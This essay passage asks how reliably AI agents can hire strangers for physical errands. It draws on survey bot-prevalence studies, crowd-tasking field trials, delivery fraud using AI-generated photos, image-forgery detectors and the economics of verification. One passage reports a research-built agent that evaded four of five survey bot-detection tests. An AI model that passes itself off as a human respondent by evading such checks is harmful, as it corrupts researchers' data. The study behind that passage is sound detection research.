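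Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how many AI agents take surveys on real platforms, and their figures also appear to differ widely. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, kept the five best of 12 tests and counted anyone who failed at least one as a possible agent. They also gave the survey in person to 211 people to measure how often the tests wrongly flag a human.

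| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

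A correction for false alarms brings the rates down a little. If the tests catch every agent and also flag 2.4% of real people, the true share of agents *p* follows from

observed rate = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.024

which gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for Mechanical Turk. Prolific's 6.0% was not significantly different from the in-person rate, so the true figure there could be close to zero. The correction also assumes that people working alone at home behave like people with a research assistant nearby. Zhang and colleagues note that some of those they flagged may have been humans who pasted text or looked up answers.

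Gordon and colleagues counted more narrowly, and their low figures warrant caution. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In a trial, the detector correctly sorted 125 surveys by AI agents and 124 by humans, but Westwood, who turned down an invitation to collaborate, objects that outsiders cannot test it. The study also used participants with high approval ratings. But Zhang and colleagues, using their own tests, also found few likely agents on Prolific, which makes the low figure there more believable.

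The flagged responses on Mechanical Turk were also too poor to have come from a modern chatbot. Gordon told Retraction Watch that they showed low comprehension and consistency, while the chatbots his team tested did better than humans on nearly every measure. Old-fashioned scripts probably produced most of the flagged responses. Gordon and colleagues found that, for a requester who wants usable work, differences in quality among human respondents mattered several times more than agents did.

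Robinson's *The Bots Have Arrived* reports that CloudResearch has now detected fully autonomous agents attempting surveys on its platforms, after months of looking and finding none. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew all five of their tests to build an agent that could beat them. Four of the tests never caught the final version, and the researchers reported no result for the fifth, reCAPTCHA, because the expert had not tried to evade it. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for humans, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. So far, cheap agents have been fairly easy to catch with a combination of checks, and the one that evaded detection was too expensive to be worth running, but falling model prices could soon change that.

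### What carries over to physical work

Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online survey data is junk, depending on the platform. He and Cuskley cite a figure of about 40% for unfiltered Mechanical Turk. As a rough guide, nine in ten workers from a screened pool do acceptable work on a short online task, compared with six in ten from an open pool. The share who make an honest attempt should be a little higher, because some bad work is honest error. Both figures come from people answering questions on a screen rather than doing physical tasks.

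The incentives behind shirking apply to errands too. If a requester pays without checking the work, the worker gains by skipping it and claiming it was done. The gain may be larger for errands, because a courier who never sets out saves an hour and a bus fare, while a survey-taker who ignores a video saves a minute or two. Paying fairly, keeping tasks short and refusing to pay for bad work should therefore help with errands as well, though survey data can't show by how much.

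Identity fraud also carries over. People who buy survey accounts could buy accounts on a gig platform, and most of the RentAHuman profiles that Helm examined were duplicates, so an agent there can't assume that each profile is a different person. The consequences are worse for physical tasks, because a man in Caracas with an American account can still answer a survey, sometimes well, but can't collect a parcel in San Francisco. An agent can avoid some of this by hiring where the platform checks its workers' documents. Prolific uses "bank-grade ID verification", according to its chief executive, Phelim Bradley. Such a check shows who opened an account, but someone else may turn up to do the job.

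Bot rates from online tasks do not apply to physical ones, because software cannot carry a parcel. A 41% failure rate on Mechanical Turk therefore does not indicate how many couriers are real. Software can, however, write a false report of a physical task. When a false account of a visit took time and some skill to write, a detailed description was at least modest evidence that someone had gone. Now a worker can have a chatbot write a detailed false account for a few cents, and perhaps add a faked photograph. An agent that pays someone to check whether a shop is open may receive a convincing description of the visit from a person who never went.

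## What changes when the task is physical

Checking whether a shop is open takes a few seconds, but unless the worker is already outside, most of the work is getting there. A failed check is also harder to replace than a bad survey answer, which someone in another country can redo within five minutes, even at midnight. For the shop, the requester needs someone who can get there before closing time, and if that person fails, it may be too late to send anyone else.

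The third premise is that what is true of online tasks is also true of physical ones. Most of the evidence on this comes from small field trials or from platforms that have since changed a great deal.

### Getting someone to the place

The largest dataset comes from an app that paid people a few dollars to photograph buildings, check prices or look at shop displays in big American cities. *The Role of Super Agents in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Musthag and Ganesan, 2012) analyses more than 400 days of the app's records and calls it by the pseudonym MobileCrowd. Requesters posted hundreds of thousands of assignments, and workers completed tens of thousands. These figures are approximate, but they imply that workers completed less than half of the assignments, and possibly closer to a tenth. Some assignments may still have been open when the data ended in September 2011.

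Almost every task on MobileCrowd required the worker to be at the location before accepting it. People who considered going but stayed home therefore never accepted, so travel lowered P(filled in time). On a market where people can accept from home, such as RentAHuman, some of the same reluctance would appear later, as workers who accept the task and never arrive. That lowers P(honest attempt) if the worker never meant to go, and P(success) if the worker tried to go but was delayed, for example by a late bus.

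The top 10% of MobileCrowd's active workers, meaning those who had completed at least one assignment, did 80% of the tasks. On Mechanical Turk, the top 10% did 75% of the tasks, according to an earlier study that Musthag and Ganesan cite. But a busy Mechanical Turk worker could take a task from anywhere, while MobileCrowd's several hundred busiest workers were spread over Los Angeles, New York, Seattle, the San Francisco Bay Area and other cities, and averaged more than four days between working sessions. An agent with an errand in one neighbourhood depends on one of them living nearby and being free, which again lowers P(filled in time).

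Kandappu, Misra and colleagues (2016), in *Campus-scale Mobile Crowd-tasking*, tested a much easier setting. They gave an app to 80 students at Singapore Management University for four weeks and paid $1 for small tasks around the campus, such as reporting the queue at a food stall or checking whether a vending machine had a certain drink. Each task expired at the end of a three-hour window. The students completed 800 of the more than 1,000 tasks posted, a little under 80%. Thirty of the 80 students did none.

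This is the most useful completion rate available for simple physical tasks, but it was measured under favorable conditions. The workers were already on site, and the average detour was about five minutes or less. A task also counted as complete once the app received the expected answers, so the true rate may have been lower.

Tasks were completed where people already were. The number of completed tasks at a location correlated strongly with how many people were usually there (0.67) and hardly at all with how many tasks the researchers had posted there (0.096). The library accounted for 43% of completions, and the hours from noon to three o'clock for 37%. On average, students who browsed the full list accepted a task only three minutes before doing it, when they were less than a minute's walk away.

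That habit is a problem for anyone with a fixed appointment. An agent that needs a person at a door at exactly 19:30 might still have no taker at 19:20, and it couldn't tell whether a willing worker was about to walk past. The researchers got earlier commitments from half of the students by recommending tasks along each student's predicted route. This group made 56% of all completions, with 22 active members against 28 in the other group. Kandappu and colleagues call the 56% a completion rate, but it doesn't show how many of the recommended tasks got done. The method also needed weeks of Wi-Fi location records for every student, which an ordinary requester wouldn't have.

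Requests for photographs may also deter workers. Only 1.6% of the tasks the students completed involved taking a picture, although those tasks needed an average detour of only half a minute. A photo task took 96 seconds to carry out, compared with 30 for a multiple-choice question, and both paid a dollar. People took plenty of pictures on MobileCrowd, where 83% of tasks involved capturing images, so workers probably dislike extra effort without extra pay. An agent that needs photographic proof of an errand should expect to pay extra for it.

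### Doormen, late starts and second chances

A punctual, well-meaning worker can still fail because of someone else. Agapie, Teevan and Monroy-Hernández (2015), in *Crowdsourcing in the Field*, saw this repeatedly when they recruited people to report on 11 events around the United States, including a craft show, a crime prevention meeting and preparations for a music festival. Of the 84 people involved, 63 gathered material on site and 21 worked remotely as writers, editors or managers. Most of the 63 were volunteers or people attending anyway. The seven events that relied entirely on paid workers used only 12 local workers in total.

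With a day's notice, the team could recruit at most three paid workers for an event, compared with up to 24 volunteers from the community behind the event. Some paid workers had to travel for up to an hour. One got the instructions 90 minutes before a meeting and nearly pulled out. At the festival, reporters received four to six tasks an hour, and one said that driving, parking and walking made that pace impossible.

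The workers sent to report on events also had to deal with other people there. Staff at a town hall had not heard that reporters were coming. The audience at one talk left all at once, so a reporter who had hoped for interviews got none. Two events started late, and some reporters stayed up to an hour longer than planned. People at several events wanted to know whom the reporters worked for. The reporters couldn't easily explain, because the researchers had told them little more than the name of a blog. One reporter told a police officer that he or she was "with" a company.

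All of this lowers the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Suppose an errand needs the shop to be open, the item to be in stock and the doorman to let the worker in, and each has an independent 95% chance. All three will happen only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857), and the worker's own mistakes would lower the success rate further. These percentages are invented, but judging by the field reports, such obstacles are probably not rare.

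Even so, each of the 11 events produced an article, and paid raters judged the articles comparable to blog posts and newspaper pieces about similar events. This is encouraging for observation tasks, but Agapie and colleagues had chosen workers by their ratings and expertise and kept a manager on call throughout. The job was also easier because a reporter who missed one interview could get a different one, while an agent that needs a particular signature can't substitute another.

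The agent also can't always retry a failed task. If a worker misses a 19:30 appointment, it is too late to send another. In the example from the first section, one attempt succeeded about 65% of the time, and retrying every recognised failure raised that to 88%. A fixed deadline doesn't change any of the three terms in the formula, but it rules out a retry, so the success rate stays at about 65%.

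The agent could instead hire two people at the start, for twice the money. If they fail independently, at least one succeeds about 88% of the time, but a metro strike would stop both. Hiring two people works for checking a shop. It works less well for handing over a drink, since David would sometimes get two Pepsis, and not at all for signing a form that exists in only one copy.

If a worker damages something, a second attempt is less likely to succeed than the first, even when there is time for one. A requester can throw away a bad survey answer, but if a worker drills through a water pipe, the next worker has to deal with a flooded wall. The agent would then have been better off if nobody had taken the job. This is an inference, since none of these field studies counted breakages.

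### Deliveries that never happened

It is unclear whether the larger saving from skipping an errand tempts more people to shirk.

Agapie and colleagues caught workers cheating at one event, a spell of severe cold in the Midwest. They had hired two local photographers to cover it, and received images that had been downloaded from the internet. They suspected that the size of the event made this easy, because thousands of pictures of snow were already online, while nobody had posted photographs of a neighbourhood crime meeting. The trial had too few paid workers to estimate a fraud rate.

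Paid survey interviewers are a natural comparison because their employers send them to an address and usually can't watch them. Some fill in the questionnaire themselves without visiting anyone, which survey researchers call curbstoning. But interviewers normally have a supervisor and a continuing job to lose, so even a well-measured rate of curbstoning would probably underestimate how often strangers hired for a single task fabricate their work.

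In late 2025 or the first days of 2026, a driver for the delivery company DoorDash accepted a food order in Austin, Texas, immediately marked it as delivered and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door. *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) reports that DoorDash permanently banned the driver and gave the customer, Byrne Hobart, a refund and credit. Hobart admitted that his story would be easy to fake, according to *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery* (ARY News, 2026). But another Austin customer described the same thing happening with a driver who had the same display name, and DoorDash's response makes Hobart's account credible.

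Organised fraud can go much further. Associated Press' *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring with others to make the company pay for deliveries that never occurred. DoorDash checks its American drivers' identity documents, matches them to a selfie and runs background checks. ABC News' *DoorDash steps up driver ID checks after traffic safety complaints* describes how some drivers get round this by renting an approved driver's account. The trade in accounts seen in online surveys evidently exists in physical work too, although a courier using a rented account may still deliver the food.

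These cases show that the fraud occurs but not how often, because none includes a count of honest deliveries. The rough online figures for acceptable work, nine in ten from a screened pool and six in ten from an open one, might be too high for errands, because faking an errand saves the worker a trip, or too low, because a local worker can't hide behind a rented server as easily and a customer notices a missing meal within minutes. None of the field studies gave the same workers matched online and physical tasks, which would be needed to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of who signs up.

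An agent that sends a parcel to an empty flat has to rely on the picture, because it can't open the front door and compare it with the picture, as Hobart could.

### Why dinner usually arrives

Delivery and ride companies complete millions of jobs a day, mostly with workers the customer has never met, which shows that strangers can do physical errands. *Outsourcing Tasks Online* found that TaskRabbit's workers also kept up when demand doubled. This evidence is a serious objection to any pessimistic reading of the field trials, and the answer lies mostly in how the companies organise the work.

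A delivery company's tasks are nearly identical. A courier collects a sealed bag from a restaurant that expects couriers and takes it to an address. Nobody has to write new instructions, and the restaurant staff don't ask why the courier is there. The reporters at the town hall had neither advantage. Standard tasks mainly raise P(success), because the company has dealt with the third parties beforehand.

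Much of the work also goes to people who do it regularly. On MobileCrowd, the top tenth of workers by earnings took an average of 4.6 minutes to complete a panoramic photograph, compared with 14.8 minutes for everyone else. They earned about $17 per hour spent on assignments, twice as much as the others, partly because they picked fewer badly paid jobs. They were also three times as likely to do several tasks on one trip, which reduces travel per task. Musthag and Ganesan found no sign that these workers had become more efficient with time on the app. The market seems to have selected good workers rather than trained them, so a requester benefits only if those workers see its offer and want it.

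Regular workers also have more to lose than someone doing a single $25 bounty. A driver who lives on delivery income suffers if the company closes the account. This should raise P(honest attempt), although nobody in these studies measured by how much.

Tracking also helps a delivery company notice a failure before the deadline, whereas an agent waiting for a photograph notices afterwards. When a courier's phone stops moving, the company can send someone else if another courier is close by. This restores some of the opportunities to retry that are lost when a task is physical.

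An agent can use all of this when its errand fits an existing service. It could have ordered David's Pepsi through an ordinary delivery app, if a nearby shop sold cold drinks and the exact minute didn't matter much. The app would have supplied the courier, the route and the replacement. But delivery apps have no option for standing outside a building and reporting who comes out, or for mending a shelf. When a task needs its own explanation, the agent has to hire someone on the open market, which has fewer of the systems that make deliveries dependable.

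### Hands and skill

Some physical tasks, such as rewiring a socket, require training that others, such as carrying a drink, don't. A skill requirement lowers two terms of the formula: the number of people who could do the job, and the chance of success if the agent hires someone who lacks the skill.

The first effect can be as large as the effect of moving the task to a small town. If only one in ten of the 100 people in the earlier model could do electrical work, the chance of finding a taker would fall from 87% to 18%. Most electricians take paid work from strangers, but they tend to have other customers and may want to inspect the job before naming a price or date.

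An agent could try to hire an unskilled person and supply the skill itself, through an earpiece or a phone screen. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), scientists said they struggled with practical tasks their experiments required, such as soldering, sawing and wiring. They liked the idea of a future AI assistant that would talk them through the work and keep a diagram on the screen. Such tools were still only a hope, but even these educated people with a strong reason to learn found the manual work hard.

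The best test of AI guidance took place in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who had eight weeks to work alone on virology and molecular biology tasks. Of these, 77 participants, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Scientists who didn't know which group a participant belonged to judged the results.

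Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to move your hands.

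Only 128 of the trial's 153 participants (84%) attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, even though it was an organised study with safety staff and a fully equipped laboratory. The rest dropped out or missed too many sessions. A requester who needs the same stranger for eight weeks has to allow for that risk as well as the risk of poor work.

Success also seems to have been concentrated in a few people. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives completion rates of 69%, 18% and 16% for the core tasks in the AI group. If success on each task had been independent, about 2% of the group would have completed all three, but 5% did. In the internet group, the expected figure was about 1% and the actual figure was 7%. Only nine people across both groups completed all three, which is too few to prove much, and some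 tasks had to follow others. Still, the pattern suggests that a handful of capable or persistent people did well throughout, and that an average success rate is a poor description of most participants.

It is now disputed how much the participants' lack of manual skill contributed to the low success rate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The 5% figure is therefore a fair measure of how novices did with mid-2025 models, but it probably doesn't predict well how they would do with current ones. A repeat of the trial could well find a larger benefit, though better advice would not prevent missed sessions.

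### From looking to laboratory work

The evidence supports a rough ranking of task types, from most to least dependable, when an agent hires strangers on the same open market at similar notice.

| Task type | Where it is most likely to fail | What rests on data | What rests on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and report | Nobody is nearby, or the worker invents the report | Just under 80% of tasks answered on a campus; fewer than half of assignments completed on MobileCrowd | How often reports are false |
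| Fetch and deliver | A shop, a doorman, traffic or a missing recipient | Delivery fraud occurs, including with AI-generated photographs | The overall failure rate on an open market |
| Install or repair | Few qualified workers; mistakes that are hard to undo | TaskRabbit's supply of domestic labour rises with demand | The success rate, and its place below deliveries |
| Skilled work over many days | Lack of skill, dropping out, one failed stage | About 6% of novices completed all the core laboratory tasks | The rate for other trades, for hired experts and with newer AI |

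The ranking is most certain at its top and bottom. Reporting on a queue is easy for anyone already there, and most people who tried eight weeks of unfamiliar laboratory work failed. However, the gap between these tasks partly reflects who did the work. A trained technician would have done far better than the novices, and an agent with enough money and lead time might hire one.

The middle of the ranking is less certain. Repairs rank below deliveries because they need more skill and can do more lasting damage when they go wrong, but this order is a sensible guess, with no direct comparison to support it. A simple repair by a well-reviewed local tradesperson could easily be safer than a parcel collection by someone with an empty profile.

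Observation ranks first if the worker is honest, but it may not if the worker is dishonest and the agent cannot check the answer. It is the easiest of the four to fake, because the worker only has to supply a few sentences or a picture. A delivery usually has a recipient who can complain, so it may be the better thing to buy from a dishonest worker.

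## Checking distant work and what the check costs

The fourth premise is that the agent can tell whether the worker did the task. An agent can't watch the door of Soho House, so it has to rely on evidence, most of which comes from the person waiting to be paid. It can make a false acceptance by being too trusting, or decide too late to send someone else. In the retry example from the first section, an agent that noticed only unfilled tasks would succeed 78% of the time. If it also caught four in five of the failed submissions before the deadline, it would succeed about 86% of the time.

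### What each kind of proof shows

To check on David's Pepsi, the agent could have asked for any of these:

| Proof | What it shows, if genuine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | The worker claims to have delivered the drink | Whether the worker went at all |
| Photograph | Someone stood at that door with a Pepsi | When, and whether David got it |
| Video | The handover, in order | The date, and whether the man is David |
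| Location record | A phone was near the door at 19:30 | Who carried it and what they did there |
| Receipt | Someone bought a Pepsi | Where the Pepsi went |
| Identity check | Who opened the worker's account | Who ran the errand, if anyone did |
| David's confirmation | The drink arrived | Whether the person replying is David |
| A second worker's visit | What the place looks like later | Anything that left no trace, such as a drink David has finished |

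A worker can fake a report, a photograph, a video, a location record and a receipt without leaving home. Asking for all five mostly makes cheating more laborious and gives the cheat more chances to contradict himself. Mehta and Deshkumar found a RentAHuman account called "Claude" that offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the GPS coordinates and other camera data left in the file. Such data will expose a careless cheat, but *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that people can easily edit ordinary metadata.

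David's word is better evidence because he gains nothing from the payment. But many errands have nobody like David. If a worker leaves a parcel at an empty flat, the agent can pay a second worker to go and look, which helps only if the second worker is a different person and actually goes. *Fog Architectures and Sensor Location Certification in Distributed Event-Based Systems* describes a proposal to have other crowd workers judge whether a report is credible. That is cheaper than a visit, but those workers have no direct knowledge of what happened.

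### What requesters ask for

YeckehZaare's audit of the May 2026 sample also shows which kinds of proof requesters want. Two people independently read every listing, and a third settled their disagreements. Of the 779 listings that were genuine tasks, 48.5% required physical action.

| Proof requested | Share of 779 listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Photograph | 37.1% |
| Identity | 30.9% |
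| Video | 26.6% |
| Screenshot | 20.3% |
| Location | 10.7% |
| Purchase, receipt or account balance | 10.3% |

The audit measured what listings requested, not what workers sent or did. The sample wasn't random, and some of the requests may have been for the task itself rather than proof of it, as in a job to photograph a shop.

Only 83 listings asked for proof of location, while 378 required physical action, so at most about 22% of the physical tasks asked for it. About 13% of all listings specified no proof or wanted only a brief written acknowledgement. The audit covered 11 kinds of evidence, all supplied by the worker, so it doesn't show how often requesters contacted a recipient or sent a second person.

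Requests for photographs were more common in listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot than in those labelled human (56.9% against 35.1%), and requests for location proof were less common (2.8% against 11.7%). The agent or bot group had only 72 listings, posted under 20 names, and YeckehZaare does not treat any of these differences as confirmed.

RentAHuman lets the requester choose the proof and judge it, and some requesters may barely check it. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an automated system that posted seven listings asking workers to phone an organisation and submit the answers in a fixed format. Software then collected the answers without a person reading them, so a worker could have filled in the form without making the call.

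### Photographs, detectors and signatures

Written reports are easy to invent, so checking distant work depends heavily on whether an agent can trust a photograph. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Someone had submitted one of the edited images, with two parked vehicles removed, as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No detector both accepted the original and rejected the edit. For 17 of the 20 edited images with a known original, most detectors accepted both versions.

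Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, was the best detector overall. It caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real photographs. The ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the real photographs. The researchers ran the general-purpose models with reasoning off or set to low, and stronger models have come out since, so an agent today could well do better.

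However, an errand photograph may be harder to judge than these images, because a picture of a parcel on a doorstep has no caption and shows no famous event. The general-purpose models used captions, watermarks and background information about the news. Kimi K3, for example, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. When the researchers cropped away the surroundings of 126 images, the general-purpose models' average catch rate fell by 13 percentage points.

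Ordinary file compression makes detection even harder. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on real and AI-generated images that had been compressed, blurred or otherwise processed, often several times. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real photograph, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the hardest set, the best ready-made conventional detector scored 0.550, and the best one trained on the team's own images scored 0.752. Most of the drop in performance came from real photographs being flagged as fake, so an honest worker may be wrongly flagged if their phone or messaging app compresses the picture.

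Screenshots and receipts probably have the same problem. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on text-heavy images made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The best detector did very well on the original files but much worse after JPEG compression.

Even a perfect detector would miss a real photograph of the wrong thing. In Agapie and colleagues' study, two photographers got their snow pictures from the internet. This was years before AI image generators, so the pictures were almost certainly real photographs.

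The alternative to catching fakes is to certify real photographs. Under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from, a camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed record of the image's origin and edits. If someone alters the image or the record afterwards, the signature no longer matches. Young and colleagues stress that a valid signature doesn't make the content true, because trust in the record depends on who signed it. They also found that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high confidence without secure hardware inside it. If a worker photographs the wrong door, a phone with such hardware can still sign the image as genuine.

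Few pictures carry these records so far. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a tracker run by a standards body for the news media, found them in 15 of 6,845 website images (0.22%) in July 2026. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, and the rest came from IPTC, Adobe and Canva, so none came from a camera or phone maker.

Phones vary in their support for signed photographs. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) reported that Samsung's Galaxy S25 signed photographs only if the user had edited them with AI. Google's Pixel 10 supports the C2PA standard, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. For now, an agent that insisted on signed photographs would probably turn away most workers because their phones can't provide them.

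### What a pass is worth

All of these checks pass some false work and fail some true work. How much the agent can rely on a pass also depends on the base rate, which is the share of submissions that were true to begin with. If *b* is the base rate, *t* is the share of true submissions that pass and *f* is the share of false ones that pass, then

share of accepted work that is true = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

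Suppose a check passes 95% of true submissions and 20% of false ones. If 85% of 1,000 submissions are true, the check passes about 808 of the 850 true ones and 30 of the 150 false ones, so 96% of the accepted work is true. If half are true, it passes 475 true ones and 100 false ones, so 83% of the accepted work is true.

The same check therefore protects an agent less in a worse pool of workers, where the agent needs protection most. In a better pool, more of the rejections are mistakes. When 85% of workers do the job, about 26% of those rejected had actually done it, compared with 6% when half of workers do the job. A mistaken rejection leaves an honest worker unpaid and may lead the agent to order the same errand again, so that it is done twice.

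A less hypothetical example uses Gemini's results on Yu and colleagues' images. If every false submission contained an AI-made picture of that kind, rejecting whatever Gemini flagged would raise the share of true submissions among those left from 85% to 93%, or from 50% to 71%. The improvement would be smaller if some cheats used old photographs.

Checking also costs money. Suppose the agent pays $25 for each accepted task and the check costs the same whether or not the work passes. At a base rate of 85%, a $5 check brings average spending per submission to $5 + (0.8375 × $25), or about $25.94. The agent gets a true, accepted completion from 80.75% of submissions, so each such completion costs $25.94 / 0.8075, or about $32. The table gives the cost per true completion in the other cases, again with invented prices.

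| | 85% of submissions true | 50% of submissions true |
|---|---|---|
| No check, everything accepted | $29 | $50 |
| $5 check | $32 | $41 |
| $25 check of equal accuracy | $57 | $83 |

In the worse pool, the cheap check saves more in wages for false work than it costs. With these error rates, it breaks even at a base rate of about 73%. The $25 check, roughly the price of sending a second worker, never saves enough in wages alone to cover its cost. A second visit would probably be more accurate than a glance at a photograph, but even a perfect $25 check would bring the cost in the better pool to about $54.

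The expensive check may still be worth buying if accepting a false report would cause further losses. In the better pool, checking prevents about 14 false acceptances for every 100 true completions. The $5 check is therefore worth buying if each false acceptance would cost the agent more than about $19 on top of the wasted pay. For the $25 check, the threshold is about $197. A false report about a Pepsi would rarely cost that much, but an agent that acts on a false report that a building is empty or a machine is switched off could easily lose more.

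### Balloons and mug shots

On 5 December 2009, the American military research agency DARPA moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT won in under nine hours. It promised $2,000 to the finder of each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited the finder, $500 to the recruiter's recruiter, and so on.

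Most of the reports MIT received were probably false, though the counts differ. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* gives more than 200 reports, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* (Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues, 2012) gives 186, of which 62 were true. Soon after the contest, a team member told MIT News that about half contained inaccurate data. If a third of the reports were true, only 70% of those accepted by the illustrative check from the previous section would have been true. If 35 in 200 were true, about half of the accepted reports would have been true.

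MIT paid only for correct sightings, so money didn't cause most of the lying. Members of rival teams admitted afterwards that they had enjoyed sending false sightings. A worker hired for an errand rarely has a rival who wants the errand to fail, so these base rates overstate how much lying to expect in ordinary gig work. They are a better guide to open calls, where anyone can answer and some people want the requester to fail.

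The MIT team sorted the reports by looking for inconsistencies. People who had really seen the same balloon described its location in different ways, by an address, a crossroads or a landmark. Fake reports of the same balloon tended to use identical wording. One person who claimed to have seen a balloon in Florida reported it from an IP address near Los Angeles. Many of the fake photographs also lacked two details that DARPA hadn't announced, a banner on the balloon and an attendant holding it.

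Other teams checked by asking people. Georgia Tech's team, which found nine balloons, telephoned the spotters when it could and nearby businesses when it couldn't, though some businesses brushed it off. A team from several information schools sent observers, one of whom exposed a fabricated picture of a balloon over Albany. Every team could also see on DARPA's website which of its guesses were right. An AI agent could do the comparing and telephoning quickly, but it would usually lack that confirmation.

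The Tag Challenge of March 2012, funded by the US State Department, was a harder search, but its results were easier to check. Teams had 12 hours to find and photograph five people in five cities, starting from a mug shot of each. Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues report in *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization* that their team won by finding three of the five, although none of its members were in the target cities.

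The winners received so few photographs that they could compare each one with the mug shot and contact the sender. Each target also wore a shirt with a code that nobody outside the contest had seen, so a legible photograph of the code was close to conclusive. Hostile outsiders caused trouble in other ways. A Twitter account with a name almost identical to the organisers' may have been trying to intercept submissions. One user sent the winning team four files that were supposedly pictures of four different targets but were all copies of the same suspicious program. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) reviews ten such contests and lists misinformation or sabotage among the lessons of four.

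### Repeated answers and hidden details

Requesters on microtask markets often check work by giving the same question to several workers and taking the majority answer. If three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. A requester can use the same method to check whether a shop is open, by paying three people to visit instead of one. But the answers won't be independent if one person holds all three accounts, or if all three workers cheat by copying the same outdated opening hours from the internet. The method also can't confirm that a worker signed a form, because only that worker was there.

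Requesters also mix in test questions whose answers they already know. *TruthTrust*, a paper on managing trust in crowd work, notes that such tests and manual re-checking can identify cheats accurately but can't keep them out beforehand and may use a lot of extra resources. For online tasks, the extra work can be small, since one test item among 20 adds about 5%. A comparable test for an errand would be a separate errand with a known result, which doubles the bill if the agent needs only one real errand. A worker who passes the test may still skip the real errand if it is harder or farther away.

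DARPA's banner and the code on the shirts suggest a cheaper method, hiding the test inside the real errand. The agent could send David a four-digit number and ask the courier to report it after the handover. A correct number would show that the courier had almost certainly dealt with David, though not that the Pepsi was cold. For a shop visit, the agent could ask what is written on a notice in the window. The method works only where the agent already has a source of information at the place, because it needs an answer to compare with the worker's.

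### When cheating pays

A check can also improve the base rate by discouraging people from cheating in the first place. Consider a worker who cares only about money. Let *E* be the value of the effort saved by skipping the task, *a* the chance of an audit that catches the cheat, *W* the pay, and *F* the future income the worker would lose if caught. Cheating then pays when

*E* > *a* × (*W* + *F*)

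If a job pays $25 and takes $20 worth of effort, both illustrative figures, a worker with no future on the platform will cheat unless the chance of an audit exceeds 80%. If the worker also stands to lose $175 of future income, any chance above 10% is enough to deter cheating. Most people are less calculating, since most survey-takers from screened pools do acceptable work even with little risk of losing their pay. The formula describes the workers the agent has most reason to worry about.

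It also assumes that an audit always catches cheating. The example check in the previous calculations catches only 80% of false submissions, so even if the agent used it on every task, a worker with no future earnings to lose would gain as much by cheating as by working. Honest workers also risk being rejected by mistake, which makes cheating more profitable than working. If the chance of that is 5%, doing the errand brings in an average of $23.75 for $20 of effort, a gain of $3.75, while cheating brings in an average of $5 for no effort.

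Higher pay can replace some auditing, but it is expensive. Raising pay from $25 to $50 per task halves the required audit rate from 80% to 40%. The agent then spends $25 more per task to save an average of $2 if each audit costs $5, or $10 if each costs $25.

Escrow puts the worker's pay at risk. If the agent paid in advance and couldn't get the money back, *W* would disappear from the right-hand side of the formula, and a worker with no future on the platform would lose nothing by being caught. But escrow doesn't improve the evidence, so if the agent accepts a fake photograph, the platform still releases the money to the cheat.

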